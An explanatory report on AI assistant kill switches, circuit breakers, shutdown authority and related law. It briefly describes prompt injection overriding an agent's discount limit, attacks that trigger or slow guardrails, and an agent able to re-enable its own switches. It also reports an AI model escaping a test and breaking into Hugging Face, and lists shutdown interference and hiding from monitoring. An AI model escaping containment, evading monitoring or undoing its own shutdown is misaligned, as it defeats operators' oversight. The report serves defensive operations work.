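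The end of the payment leak suggests that ChatGPT went offline at 10 a.m., almost two hours before OpenAI announced that it had found the cause. If OpenAI had hidden only chat history, account pages could have kept showing strangers' card details during that time. It was also sensible to restore ChatGPT without chat history, the feature that had exposed the problem, because most people could then use the service again.

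### Stop first or cut first?

OpenAI stopped everything and then restored parts. An operator can also do the reverse, starting with a narrow cut and widening it if the harm continues. Comparing these two sequences is more useful than comparing a narrow cut with a shutdown that lasts until the final repair, because a full shutdown can be short.

In the retailer example, if the repair takes four hours, staff could stop everything for 30 minutes while they find the right cut on an isolated copy of the assistant, then reopen the rest. This would cost 0.5 × £10,000 + 3.5 × £1,000 = £8,500.

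If disabling the connector immediately works, it costs 4 × £1,000 = £4,000. If it doesn't work and they take 15 minutes to notice, the extra leaking costs £25,000. They then have to stop everything for 30 minutes, which brings the total to £33,500. Disabling the connector first is cheaper on average than a full shutdown if q, the chance that it fails, is below about 15%.

In general, with s for the length of the full stop and t for the time staff need to notice that a narrow cut has failed, cutting first is better when:

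**qHt < (1 − q)(1 − f)Vs**

Both times make a large difference to the highest q at which the retailer should cut first:

| Time to notice a failed cut | If a full stop takes 30 minutes | If a full stop takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35% | 68% |
| 15 minutes | 15% | 42% |
| 1 hour | 4% | 15% |

An operator with good monitoring can reasonably try a narrow cut even when it is far from certain of the cause, but one that learns of failures only from customers' complaints should usually shut down the whole assistant first.

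A rare fault shows up sooner in an assistant that answers more questions. Staff at a small operator would have to provoke the fault with test questions instead of waiting for it.

The table assumes that staff find the right cut during the full stop, but they may not. Stopping everything also removes the live traffic that might have helped them find the problem. If a single further leak would do irreversible harm, cutting first is a poor choice even when the table favors it, because a fast check only limits harm that builds up over time.

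The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises operators to prioritize stopping ongoing harm, make containment reversible, and restore features gradually with stronger controls. This guidance is compatible with starting with either a narrow cut or a full shutdown. If operators can't yet tell whether the harm is continuing, prioritizing stopping it probably means a short full shutdown.

### The Copilot fault of early 2026

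Microsoft's response to a Copilot fault was almost the opposite of OpenAI's in 2023. Companies can set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing emails labelled confidential. A bug made Copilot Chat ignore the policy for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft attributed the bug to a "code issue" in an advisory quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

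Microsoft dated the fault from 21 January, although it is unclear whether the bug began then or customers first reported it then. The company issued its first alert on 3 February. The Stack, which saw the alerts, reported in *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* that Microsoft had found the bug and started to deploy a patch within three hours of logging it. But on 19 February, 16 days after the first alert, the patch was still reaching the last affected customers. Neither The Stack's account nor Microsoft's statement mentions the company switching off Copilot, or its access to email, in the meantime.

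Microsoft's statement contains the best argument for leaving Copilot on. The company stressed that the user had written the emails, and that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already entitled to see. If that is right, H was low for most customers. Copilot had about 15 million paid seats, so turning it off for everyone would have done far more harm than the fault did.

But H was higher for some customers. A law firm that had promised clients to keep their letters away from AI tools would have broken that promise even if only a letter's author saw its summary. The summary might also have ended up in a document that other people could read. Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations and, according to TechInformed, didn't disclose how many customers the fault affected.

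There was an obvious narrow cut, which was to stop Copilot from reading the two folders. From the model's three costs, this beats leaving everything running when:

**fV < (1 − q)H**

Once Microsoft knew that the bug affected only those folders, q was probably small. Cutting off Copilot's access to them would have been a nuisance for people who wanted it to search their sent mail, but for a law firm it would surely have been better than 16 days of broken policy. Ideally, Microsoft would have let each customer decide.

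This would have worked only if Microsoft had already built such a switch. A switch written in February might have reached customers as slowly as the patch did. Customers could do little themselves. Office365ITPros recommends Restricted Content Discovery as an additional protection, but that setting hides SharePoint sites and does nothing for mailboxes.

### Should a degraded service count as available?

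Many operators promise a level of availability, such as 99.9% of the time. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) explains that such a target, called a service-level objective, quantifies "almost always". Over a 30-day month, a target of 99% allows 7.2 hours of outage, 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes, and 99.99% allows 4.3 minutes.

A four-hour shutdown uses up more than five months' allowance at 99.9%. What a four-hour narrow cut uses up depends on how the operator counts it. If one question in ten needs the missing source, and questions arrive evenly:

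| How the operator counts the four hours | Outage recorded | Within 43.2 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant was available | 0 minutes | Yes |
| One tenth of it was unavailable | 24 minutes | Yes |
| The assistant was unavailable | 240 minutes | No |

If an operator counts any missing source as an outage, most availability targets become impossible to meet. Treynor and colleagues warn that a service is "only as available as the sum of your dependencies". If an assistant has 12 sources, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, all 12 are available only 98.8% of the time. The operator would record about 8.6 hours of outage a month, even if nobody asked a question that needed the missing source.

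How long ChatGPT counts as unavailable depends on the definition. OpenAI had at least one incident open for 187 of the 744 hours in July 2026, according to Pingoru's *ChatGPT Outage History* (2026), a third-party tracker. That is a quarter of the month, but the count includes incidents of any severity, so ChatGPT was not necessarily unavailable for all of that time.

Counting every degraded hour as available is no better, because a source could stay off for months without affecting the figures. Eric Brewer's *Lessons from Giant-Scale Services* addresses this problem in web services with two measures, yield and harvest. Marc's Blog (2014) quotes the definitions from earlier work by Fox and Brewer. Yield is the probability of completing a request, and harvest is the fraction of the data that the response reflects. A full shutdown reduces yield to zero, while a narrow cut can leave yield at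 100% and reduce only harvest.

These measures fit a search engine better than an assistant. If a search engine loses one twelfth of its pages, nearly every search still returns something useful. If the retailer's assistant loses the orders database, a customer who asks about an order gets no useful answer, while one who asks about opening hours notices no difference. An average harvest of 92% doesn't describe either customer's experience. Yield can also mislead, since software may count "I can't check your order" as a completed request.

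It is therefore fairest to count questions. A question the assistant would normally answer counts as unanswered if it refuses because a source is missing, and an answer that is wrong for the same reason should count as worse than a refusal. This gives staff credit for the nine in ten answers that a narrow cut preserves, while still counting the one in ten that is lost.

However it is counted, availability measures outages but not H. In the earlier example, stopping for 30 minutes and then cutting narrowly would record 30 + 21 = 51 minutes of outage, which breaks the 99.9% target. Cutting first would record only 24 minutes if it worked. Stopping first is still the better sequence whenever q is above 15%, but the target doesn't reflect this. An operator that judges staff by availability alone therefore encourages them to leave a leaking assistant on. It could avoid this by reporting deliberate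 safety shutdowns separately from technical failures.

### What narrow switches cost

Every additional switch is more software that can go wrong. Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, and this time a kill switch caused it. Engineers were following the standard procedure to turn off an internal tool for testing firewall rules. The switch had worked before, but nobody had ever used it on a rule that triggers a further set of rules (Cloudflare, 2025).

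The switch correctly skipped the further rules, but faulty code that had been there for years then looked for their results, found nothing and crashed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the failure as being "burned by a system designed to improve reliability." The setting had spread to the whole network within seconds, and about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves failed for about 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change.

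An AI assistant could fail in the same way. For example, the software that combines search results might expect at least one result from each source and crash when a switch disables a source. The retailer would then get the full shutdown it was trying to avoid.

Testing each switch separately would catch this error but could miss errors that involve two or more switches. A full shutdown has only one setting to test, while 12 switches have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of on and off, and 20 have over a million. No operator will test them all, so an unusual emergency may require a combination that nobody has tried.

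The harm also continues while staff choose between switches. The retailer's leak costs about £1,667 a minute, and a correct narrow cut saves £150 a minute compared with a full shutdown, so each minute spent choosing costs as much as about 11 minutes of unnecessary shutdown. If staff discuss the options for five minutes, the narrow cut has to last almost an hour before its savings cover the loss from the delay.

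ServiceNow's approach could add to this delay. Pitre argues that staff need to know which business processes depend on an agent before they shut it down. That information is useful if software has already mapped those processes, as ServiceNow's does, but the need for it doesn't justify leaving the discount agent running while somebody finds out.

An operator can keep most of the benefit of narrow cuts with a few tested groups of switches. The retailer could have one group for all sources of customer data, one for everything that lets the assistant take actions, and one for the whole assistant. Turning off all customer data would disrupt the service more than disabling one connector, but it would still stop the leak if it came from a different customer database. In the model, this broader cut raises f a little and may lower q a lot.

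### Limits that work before anyone uses a switch

Operators need a kill switch because without one they can't stop a fault they didn't foresee. But kill switches can disrupt agents' legitimate work, as TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* acknowledges even though it recommends them. Some writers think operators rely on them too much. Smith (2026), *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, has the subtitle "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't", the first half of which is an exaggeration.

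But a switch helps only after someone notices a problem, while permanent limits work before that. For example, if the 10% limit on Pitre's discount agent exists only in the agent's instructions, an attacker's instructions may override it. If the checkout software rejects any discount above 10%, the agent can offer 100% but no customer will get it. Staff would still have to pause the agent and clean up its memory, but they could do so without a rushed shutdown.

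Permanent limits also make narrow cuts safer. If the database restricted the orders connector to the logged-in customer's orders, many faults in the assistant couldn't expose anyone else's. After the 2023 outage, OpenAI similarly added checks that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. If such a limit reduced the retailer's potential harm from £100,000 an hour to £20,000, a narrow cut would be better than a full shutdown whenever q was below 45%, rather than 9%.

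## Who should control the switches, and how can they fail?

Many organisations have not settled who may turn off their AI systems, or how. In a poll of more than 3,400 people working in areas such as IT audit, security and privacy, the professional association ISACA (2026) found that 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour. According to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process. Some of these people probably work in teams that would never handle a shutdown, so the organisations may be better prepared than the figures suggest.

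### Who may stop what

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the escalator stop button, which anyone may press, to show two ways a stop can go wrong. The first is that no one presses the button in time. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The second is that someone presses the button without cause, which can also injure riders.

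An operator has to weigh the same two failures, stopping too late and stopping by mistake. In the earlier retailer example, the leak costs £100,000 an hour and a full shutdown costs £10,000 an hour. If the engineer on duty has to wait 15 minutes for a manager's approval, the delay costs (£100,000 − £10,000) × 0.25 = £22,500. A mistaken shutdown that lasts 15 minutes costs £2,500. The retailer should therefore let one person stop the assistant, unless it expects more than nine mistaken shutdowns for every real leak.

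Requiring two people also makes it more likely that nobody can act. Suppose three people are on call, and each has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes. At least one will answer 99.2% of the time, but at least two will answer only 89.6% of the time.

Restarting is different. A mistaken restart resumes the leak, there is usually time to check, and the person who wants the service back may be under pressure to meet an availability target. A reasonable division for the retailer would be:

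| Action | Who may do it | Second approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a document or disable one source | Anyone on duty | No |
| Disable all customer data, or stop the whole assistant | Anyone on duty, who then tells the incident commander | No |
| Reconnect a source or restart the assistant | The incident commander | Yes, from somebody who has checked the fix |
| Delete evidence, or change who holds these powers | An administrator | Yes |

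The incident commander is the person in charge of the response. In a sample matrix from CoSAI, the commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer carries it out, and the legal team is consulted. Consulting the legal team could cause a long delay in the middle of the night. CoSAI also recommends setting authority and decision thresholds in advance, and the lawyers could give their advice then.

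Letting one person shut down the assistant is less suitable when stopping is itself dangerous, such as when an agent is halfway through a batch of payments. For these cases, the operator should prepare a switch in advance that finishes or reverses the current payment before stopping, so that whoever is on duty doesn't have to work out a safe order of steps.

Perez also examined real incidents of AI harm, which two language models had coded under a fixed protocol. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after filtering, there was no stop. Where a stop had been possible, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional element, such as the authority to act. Cases involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical means. Operators of question-answering assistants may therefore gain more from settling who can order a stop, while operators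 of agents may gain more from building better switches.

### When two people must agree

A central control that can stop everything is also useful to an attacker. On 11 March 2026, attackers wiped devices across the medical technology company Stryker. SANS (2026) relays reports that they did it with Microsoft Intune, which administrators use to manage a company's computers. A week later, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices.

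The advice to require a second approval suits wiping because wiping can't be undone. Shutting down an assistant is usually reversible, so a thief with one stolen account could cause an outage but wouldn't destroy anything. The second approval is better reserved for permanent deletion, restarting, and changes to permissions.

According to Government Digital Service instructions, a "super admin" can grant themselves the permissions needed to switch GOV.UK Chat off. This helps in an emergency, but the same permissions presumably let them switch it back on. Someone who stole a super admin account could therefore undo a shutdown unless the software requires a second approval.

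### Access when the login system is down

A switch is no use if nobody can log in to reach it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in both of the company's late-2025 outages, security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair, and some internal systems had failed too. The November failure also took down Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots. The customer login page used Turnstile, so customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings.

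"Break glass" access, named after the box around a fire alarm, lets certain people gain extra powers in an emergency by a route that doesn't depend on the usual systems. Cloudflare had limited such access to a handful of people and a few tools, but by May 2026 it had built backup routes for 18 important services and made them more widely available.

Giving more people access to the switches gives attackers more accounts to steal. Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *Google系统架构解密*, the Chinese edition of a book by Google engineers, recommend that every emergency bypass trigger an alert and a prompt audit. They also advise keeping bypasses rare, because staff who see dozens a week can't tell an attack from normal use.

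An AI assistant's emergency account can have far fewer permissions than an ordinary administrator's because it only needs to turn things off. If it can't read data, restore connections or restart the assistant, someone who steals it can at worst cause an outage.

### Records of each use

Besides requiring a comment, as GOV.UK Chat does, the software should record who made the change, when they made it, the old and new settings, and who approved it. Otherwise, investigators would have to rely on a comment written in a hurry.

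The same record should cover automatic cuts, including the alarms that caused them. It should sit in a separate system where administrators can add entries but not alter them, because the person who misused a switch may be an administrator. Staff also need the recorded times to work out which users received bad answers before the cut.

### Keeping the switch out of the assistant's reach

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tests ways to halt harmful agents from outside. It takes its definition of a kill switch from industrial machinery, where the ability to halt a process lies outside the process itself. An instruction to stop when asked doesn't meet this definition, because it works only if the model obeys.

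The assistant's account should have no permission to change the switch settings, the gateway's rules, its own permissions or the audit log. It should also have no indirect way to change them. A coding agent that can edit the gateway's configuration files can turn a source back on without opening the settings page, and an agent that works in an administrator's browser may inherit the administrator's permissions.

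An operator might still let monitoring software turn things off. This is safer than letting it turn them on, but it means that anything that can trigger the software can disrupt the service by causing a shutdown.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker cuts off a component without waiting for a person. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states, named after electrical circuits, in which current flows only when the circuit is closed:

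- **Closed:** calls go through normally while the breaker counts recent failures. If the count passes a threshold within a set period, the breaker opens.
- **Open:** every call fails immediately, and a timer runs.
- **Half-open:** when the timer ends, the breaker lets a few calls through as a test. If they succeed, it closes and resets its count. If any fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

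The half-open state also protects a recovering database from a flood of calls. Each source should have its own breaker, because a shared one could cut off eleven healthy sources when the twelfth fails.

Microsoft includes a breaker in Azure API Management, a gateway that companies can place in front of AI models. In Microsoft's example, three server errors within an hour stop all calls to a service for an hour. The gateway's servers don't share their error counts, so if ten servers each counted two errors, 20 errors could occur without stopping any calls. An overloaded Azure OpenAI model may also return an instruction to wait up to a day before trying again. A breaker that follows this instruction could leave the assistant without its model for that long, so staff need a way to override the breaker.

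These breakers count errors, so they don't detect leaks. When the orders connector returns a stranger's order, it responds promptly with the usual success code. To react to leaks, the breakers need alarms from software that looks for signs such as personal data or planted instructions.

The half-open test is also of little use after a leak. If one answer in 1,000 contains somebody else's order, ten test calls will all look fine 99% of the time. A breaker that opens because of a suspected leak should stay open until a person closes it.

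### How many alarms should stop a service?

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and the assistant gets one million harmless requests a day:

**1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms a day**

An alarm every 86 seconds is about 1,000 a day. If each one shut the assistant down for ten minutes, the assistant would be available only about 13% of the time. If there were 20 real attacks a day and the detector caught 18, more than 98% of its alarms would be false.

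A single alarm should therefore have a small effect, such as holding back one answer or quarantining one document. Larger cuts should require several alarms within a short time. The retailer could stop the whole assistant after 20 alarms in ten minutes, or disable the orders connector after six alarms from that connector alone. Suppose the connector handles a tenth of requests, and a leak affects one in 1,000 of all answers, of which the detector catches 90%:

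| Rule | False alarms expected in ten minutes | How often false alarms alone cause a cut | Average time to react to the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 alarms from the whole assistant | 7 | About twice a year | Over three hours |
| 6 alarms from the orders connector | 0.7 | About every 12 weeks | About 15 minutes |

(This assumes that alarms are independent, that traffic is even, and that the software starts a new count every ten minutes.)

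Counting alarms by source works much better here. The leak adds only about six alarms every ten minutes, which are hard to notice in a total that already includes seven false ones but easy to notice in the count for a single source, which is normally one or zero. A mistaken shutoff also does less harm, since it removes only one connector.

False alarms are often not independent. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors of planted instructions on harmless text that tools return to agents. One of them, PIGuard, classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence. An assistant that used PIGuard could raise an alarm every time somebody changed a password, and many changes in a short time could shut the assistant down.

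The detectors' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of the tool results in one set of tasks. Because a task usually involves several results, these false alarms would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks. Even Horizon-Labs, which caught the most attacks in both sets of agent tasks, flagged 0.7% of harmless results in one set, or 7,000 per million.

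A detector's false-alarm rate in one set of agent tasks predicted its rate in the other fairly well, but its rate on ordinary text did not. Operators should therefore test a detector on their own recorded tool results before letting it control a switch.

Making a detector stricter can also make it unusable. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retrained a detector on the attacks it had missed. Successful attacks on two kinds of web agent fell from about 90% to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one kind and 76.7% for the other.

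### Shutdowns that outsiders provoke

If alarms can stop a service, an attacker can try to stop it by triggering them. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated attacks that used a safeguard's false alarms to block legitimate users. *From Shield to Target* (2026) attacked guardrails, which are models that check what other models read or write. The attack made checks up to 148 times slower, so a half-second check could take 74 seconds. When several agents shared a guardrail, the delay spread to the other agents.

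The first defence is to block as little as possible. If a suspicious message stops only the conversation it came from, the sender gains nothing by sending it. The software can also count at most one alarm per account towards the threshold for any wider block, so that one person can't reach it alone. If many accounts raise alarms about the same document, the right response is to quarantine that document.

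Every check should have a time and cost limit, after which the software refuses that request and continues with the others. Separate guardrail capacity for each group of users stops one group from slowing down the rest. *From Shield to Target* found that simple defences did not fully solve the problem, so these measures limit the damage without preventing every attack.

A person should normally confirm a full shutdown, because an outsider who learned how to trigger an automatic one could keep the assistant offline for days. An assistant that makes payments is an exception. It could pause payments automatically and keep answering questions while somebody investigates.

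### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Switches can also fail without an attacker, as in Cloudflare's 25-minute outage, when a kill switch exposed an old fault in the code. Engineers used the switch while trying to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. They were gradually enlarging a buffer, the memory that holds web requests while Cloudflare inspects them. The firewall testing tool couldn't handle the new size, so they turned it off with a second system, which didn't make changes gradually.

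Cloudflare says the failure began at 08:47 UTC, and the change had reached its whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal at 09:12. The affected customers accounted for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. They were all on an older version of its software and used a particular set of firewall rules. The newer version, written in a programming language that prevents this type of error, kept working.

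The plan Cloudflare made after its November outage would probably have limited the damage, but engineers hadn't finished implementing it. By May 2026, most internal configuration changes reached the network in stages and reversed automatically if something went wrong.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google's failure began with new code for checking quotas, the limits on how much customers can use. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers installed the code region by region from 29 May. The faulty part didn't run during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. It also had no feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault in testing.

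On 12 June, a policy with blank fields was added to the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The software that authorises requests couldn't handle the blanks and crashed repeatedly in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had a "red button" to turn off the faulty check, but it wasn't ready until about 25 minutes into the incident, and they didn't finish rolling it out until 40 minutes in.

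In some large regions, all the restarting servers then contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google (2025) reports that the whole incident lasted three hours and that every other region was working again within two. Google did not give the share of traffic that failed in either report.

*Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) finds it puzzling that there was a red button but no feature flag, because such buttons are usually built on flags. A flag limits how many people a fault reaches, while a red button only shortens how long it affects everyone.

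### What carries over to an AI gateway

An AI gateway can fail in both of these ways, because it also has code that runs only in unusual conditions and settings that reach every server at once. Staged changes would help, but they slow the response. In the retailer's leak, trying a narrow switch on one server for 30 seconds before using it everywhere would allow about £833 of further harm, which is worth accepting to avoid a crash. A full shutdown is simpler and staff can test it more thoroughly, so it should take effect everywhere immediately.

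If thousands of programs retry the moment an assistant reopens after a shutdown, they can overload the gateway or exceed the model supplier's limits. Google's remedy is for programs to wait a random and increasing time between attempts. An operator can also admit users gradually.

Google's outage also affected identity management, monitoring and access to its Gemini models. An operator that relied on Google for all three could have lost its login, its alarms and its assistant at the same time. Google's status page was down too, and the first public report took about an hour to appear. A fallback notice and an emergency login should therefore run on a different supplier's systems.

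Other lessons don't transfer so well. Both companies decided to let more traffic through when a check breaks. That makes sense for a website whose bot detector has failed, but if the broken check is the one that keeps strangers' orders out of answers, letting traffic through causes the leak. Cloudflare now tries the last working settings first, then decides case by case whether to allow or refuse traffic. An AI operator could do the same.

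If the retailer's assistant crashes when staff disable the orders connector, they should leave the connector off and treat the crash as an unplanned full shutdown until they repair the software. Reversing the last change ended Cloudflare's outage, but here it would reconnect the leaking source.

### Drills

CoSAI recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency. These exercises can reveal that two managers each expect the other to decide, but staff can find a fault like Cloudflare's only by using the switches.

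A drill for one switch could go like this:

1. Describe a fault to somebody on the ordinary on-call rota, and let them find the right control. The engineer who built the switch shouldn't take part.
2. Record when they log in, when they change the setting, when the last server obeys it and when the last running answer ends.
3. Ask questions that need the disabled source and questions that don't, to check that the first group fails properly and the second still works.
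4. Check every other program that depends on the assistant or the source.
5. Use the assistant's own account to try to reverse the switch. The settings store should refuse, whatever the model does.
6. Restart under the two-person rule, with realistic traffic, and check the audit record.

At least one drill should begin with the normal login system unavailable. Cloudflare practised in small teams before drilling its emergency access with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

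The Government Digital Service suggests switching off GOV.UK Chat in its development environment, which nobody else depends on, to check that it returns the right error. Several teams use another copy, called Integration, and according to the instructions, turning it off may stop their developers from working and disrupt demonstrations. A planned drill there, with notice to those teams, would show whether their software handles the error or crashes.

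Test copies rarely have as much traffic as the real service, so they may not reveal a restart surge like Google's. Briefly shutting down the live assistant at a quiet hour is a better test. A five-minute shutdown would use less than an eighth of the 43.2 minutes of downtime a month that a 99.9% availability target allows. An operator whose users can't tolerate an outage could replay recorded traffic on a full-sized copy instead.

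Staff should also test each switch on every kind of thing it can disable, which might have caught Cloudflare's fault. A policy with blank fields triggered Google's fault, so drills on a copy of the system should include missing and malformed settings. Operators should repeat the relevant drills after any change to the gateway, the connectors or the people on call, because the time measured in an earlier drill may have depended on someone who has since left.

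## What do laws and standards require?

Most of the main laws and standards cover stopping a whole AI system, and some apply only to high-risk uses or very powerful models. None of them requires operators to build a switch for each data source, although EU data-protection law comes close for personal data.

The most relevant documents are the EU's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a voluntary framework from the American standards agency NIST, a questionnaire called HECVAT that universities send to software vendors, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress.

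| Provision | Who has to follow it | What they must be able to stop | Cutting off one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | The whole system | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems | A system that breaks the Act | Permitted, if it corrects the breach |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Their own use of a risky system | Not mentioned |
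| GDPR, Articles 17 and 18 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Use of one person's data | Required in practice |
| NIST framework, MANAGE 2.4 | Nobody, unless a contract or policy adopts it | A system that departs from its intended use | Not mentioned, but a later NIST profile allows for it |
| HECVAT | Vendors whose customers send it | A product's AI features | Covers AI features, not data sources |
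| AI Kill Switch Act (not yet law) | Companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from a very powerful system | The system and access to it | Required for single accounts, not mentioned for data sources |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or put their name on it, from deployers, which use it in their work. A public body that builds its own assistant can be both. The three articles in the table cover only high-risk systems, such as those that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for benefits. A shop's assistant that answers questions about orders wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

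Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". An assistant with a switch for each of its 12 data sources but no way to stop the whole system wouldn't meet this requirement. Halting an agent halfway through a payment may not leave it in a safe state.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If one contaminated database caused the breach, disconnecting that database could count as a correction, provided the system still works properly without it.

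Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Suppose a scrambled table of rates leads a benefits system to turn down people who qualify. Because the article refers to suspending use of "that system", it would be safer to stop using the whole system until the provider agrees that disabling the table is enough, although staff could argue that disabling it removes the danger. Deployers must also give the people who oversee the system the authority to do so, which is hard to reconcile with making an engineer wait for a manager before stopping it.

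The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk uses such as benefits and recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, none of the three articles applies yet, but an operator should confirm the date for its own system in the EU's Official Journal.

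### Erasure and restriction under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies to any assistant that handles personal data, whether or not it is high-risk. Britain's version includes the same two rights.

Someone who finds their home address in an assistant's answers can ask the operator to erase it under Article 17 of the GDPR if, for example, the operator had no lawful reason to use it. The operator must act without undue delay and normally has a month to tell the person what it has done. Marking the address as deleted probably doesn't count as erasure until the database has removed the text, and the operator must also erase any copies elsewhere. The operator can keep data it needs for legal claims, which may justify keeping some of the evidence.

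Article 18 of the GDPR gives people a right to restriction, which is very close to quarantine. The GDPR defines restriction as the "marking of stored personal data" to limit its future use. A person can demand this, for instance, while the operator checks a fact the person disputes. The operator may keep the data but can do little else with it without the person's consent.

A "quarantined" field on each chunk is a natural way to comply. But the operator must tell the person before lifting the restriction, so an administrator shouldn't simply clear the field when a review ends. Searching the quarantined chunks to decide whether an answer needs a notice also uses the data, so the operator should probably leave restricted chunks out of that search.

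If an assistant has shown a person's address to strangers, the operator must usually tell the data-protection regulator within 72 hours of learning about it. If the risk to the person is high, the operator must also tell that person without undue delay.

### NIST's guidance and the universities' questionnaire

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists outcomes that organisations can choose to aim for. Item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. An operator that has a working shutdown mechanism but has not made anyone responsible for using it would meet only half of this item.

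The item refers to whole systems. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI also suggests that organisations set criteria for deactivation and decide when to apply them to one context of use instead of the whole system. It recommends telling users about workarounds and alternative processes. Disabling a single data source and clearly notifying users fits this advice well.

In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Under that framework, organisations should contain incidents but can decide which parts of a system to disable. NIST is also adapting its much more detailed catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents. The catalogue already has an optional control that automatically disables a system after any security violation the organisation has specified. If an operator adopted this control for an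 assistant, false alarms would make the automatic shutdowns risky.

None of the NIST documents discusses narrow cuts in as much detail as the Japanese framework, which is also voluntary.

Organisations that buy an assistant instead of building one can use HECVAT, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, to ask vendors whether they can disable their product's AI features in a timely manner during an incident. A vendor could honestly answer yes even if its only switch turned off every AI feature for every customer. A university should also ask who can use the switch, how many minutes it takes, whether it works for one data source, and whether background copying stops too. It should put the answers in the contract, because a questionnaire alone may be hard to enforce.

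### The American AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This includes companies that operate a product built on somebody else's model, so the bill could cover a large software vendor as well as the model's developer, but almost certainly not a retailer with a customer-service assistant.

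Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a single account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The third is a form of selective disabling. The bill would also make the Department of Homeland Security consider finer measures, which the department could reject. These would require companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), overstates the bill by listing the ability to slow systems down among its requirements.

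The department could order a slowdown or shutdown only after a "covered incident", which would rarely include a leaked customer database. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, hiding from monitoring, and pursuing goals that the developer or operator didn't intend.

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to two events of 2026. An OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the government used export law to cut off two Anthropic models. The bill probably wouldn't cover either event. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, while the Hugging Face breach began inside a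 test and involved an unreleased model. The Anthropic order was apparently about a way for users to get around a model's safeguards, and a weakness that hasn't yet led to an incident doesn't seem to meet the bill's definition.

Supporters of the bill argue that no law ensures companies can stop their most powerful systems. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, also thinks the requirement would help business: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that shutdowns could interrupt the work of companies that depend on these models. The bill partly accounts for this by requiring the department to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

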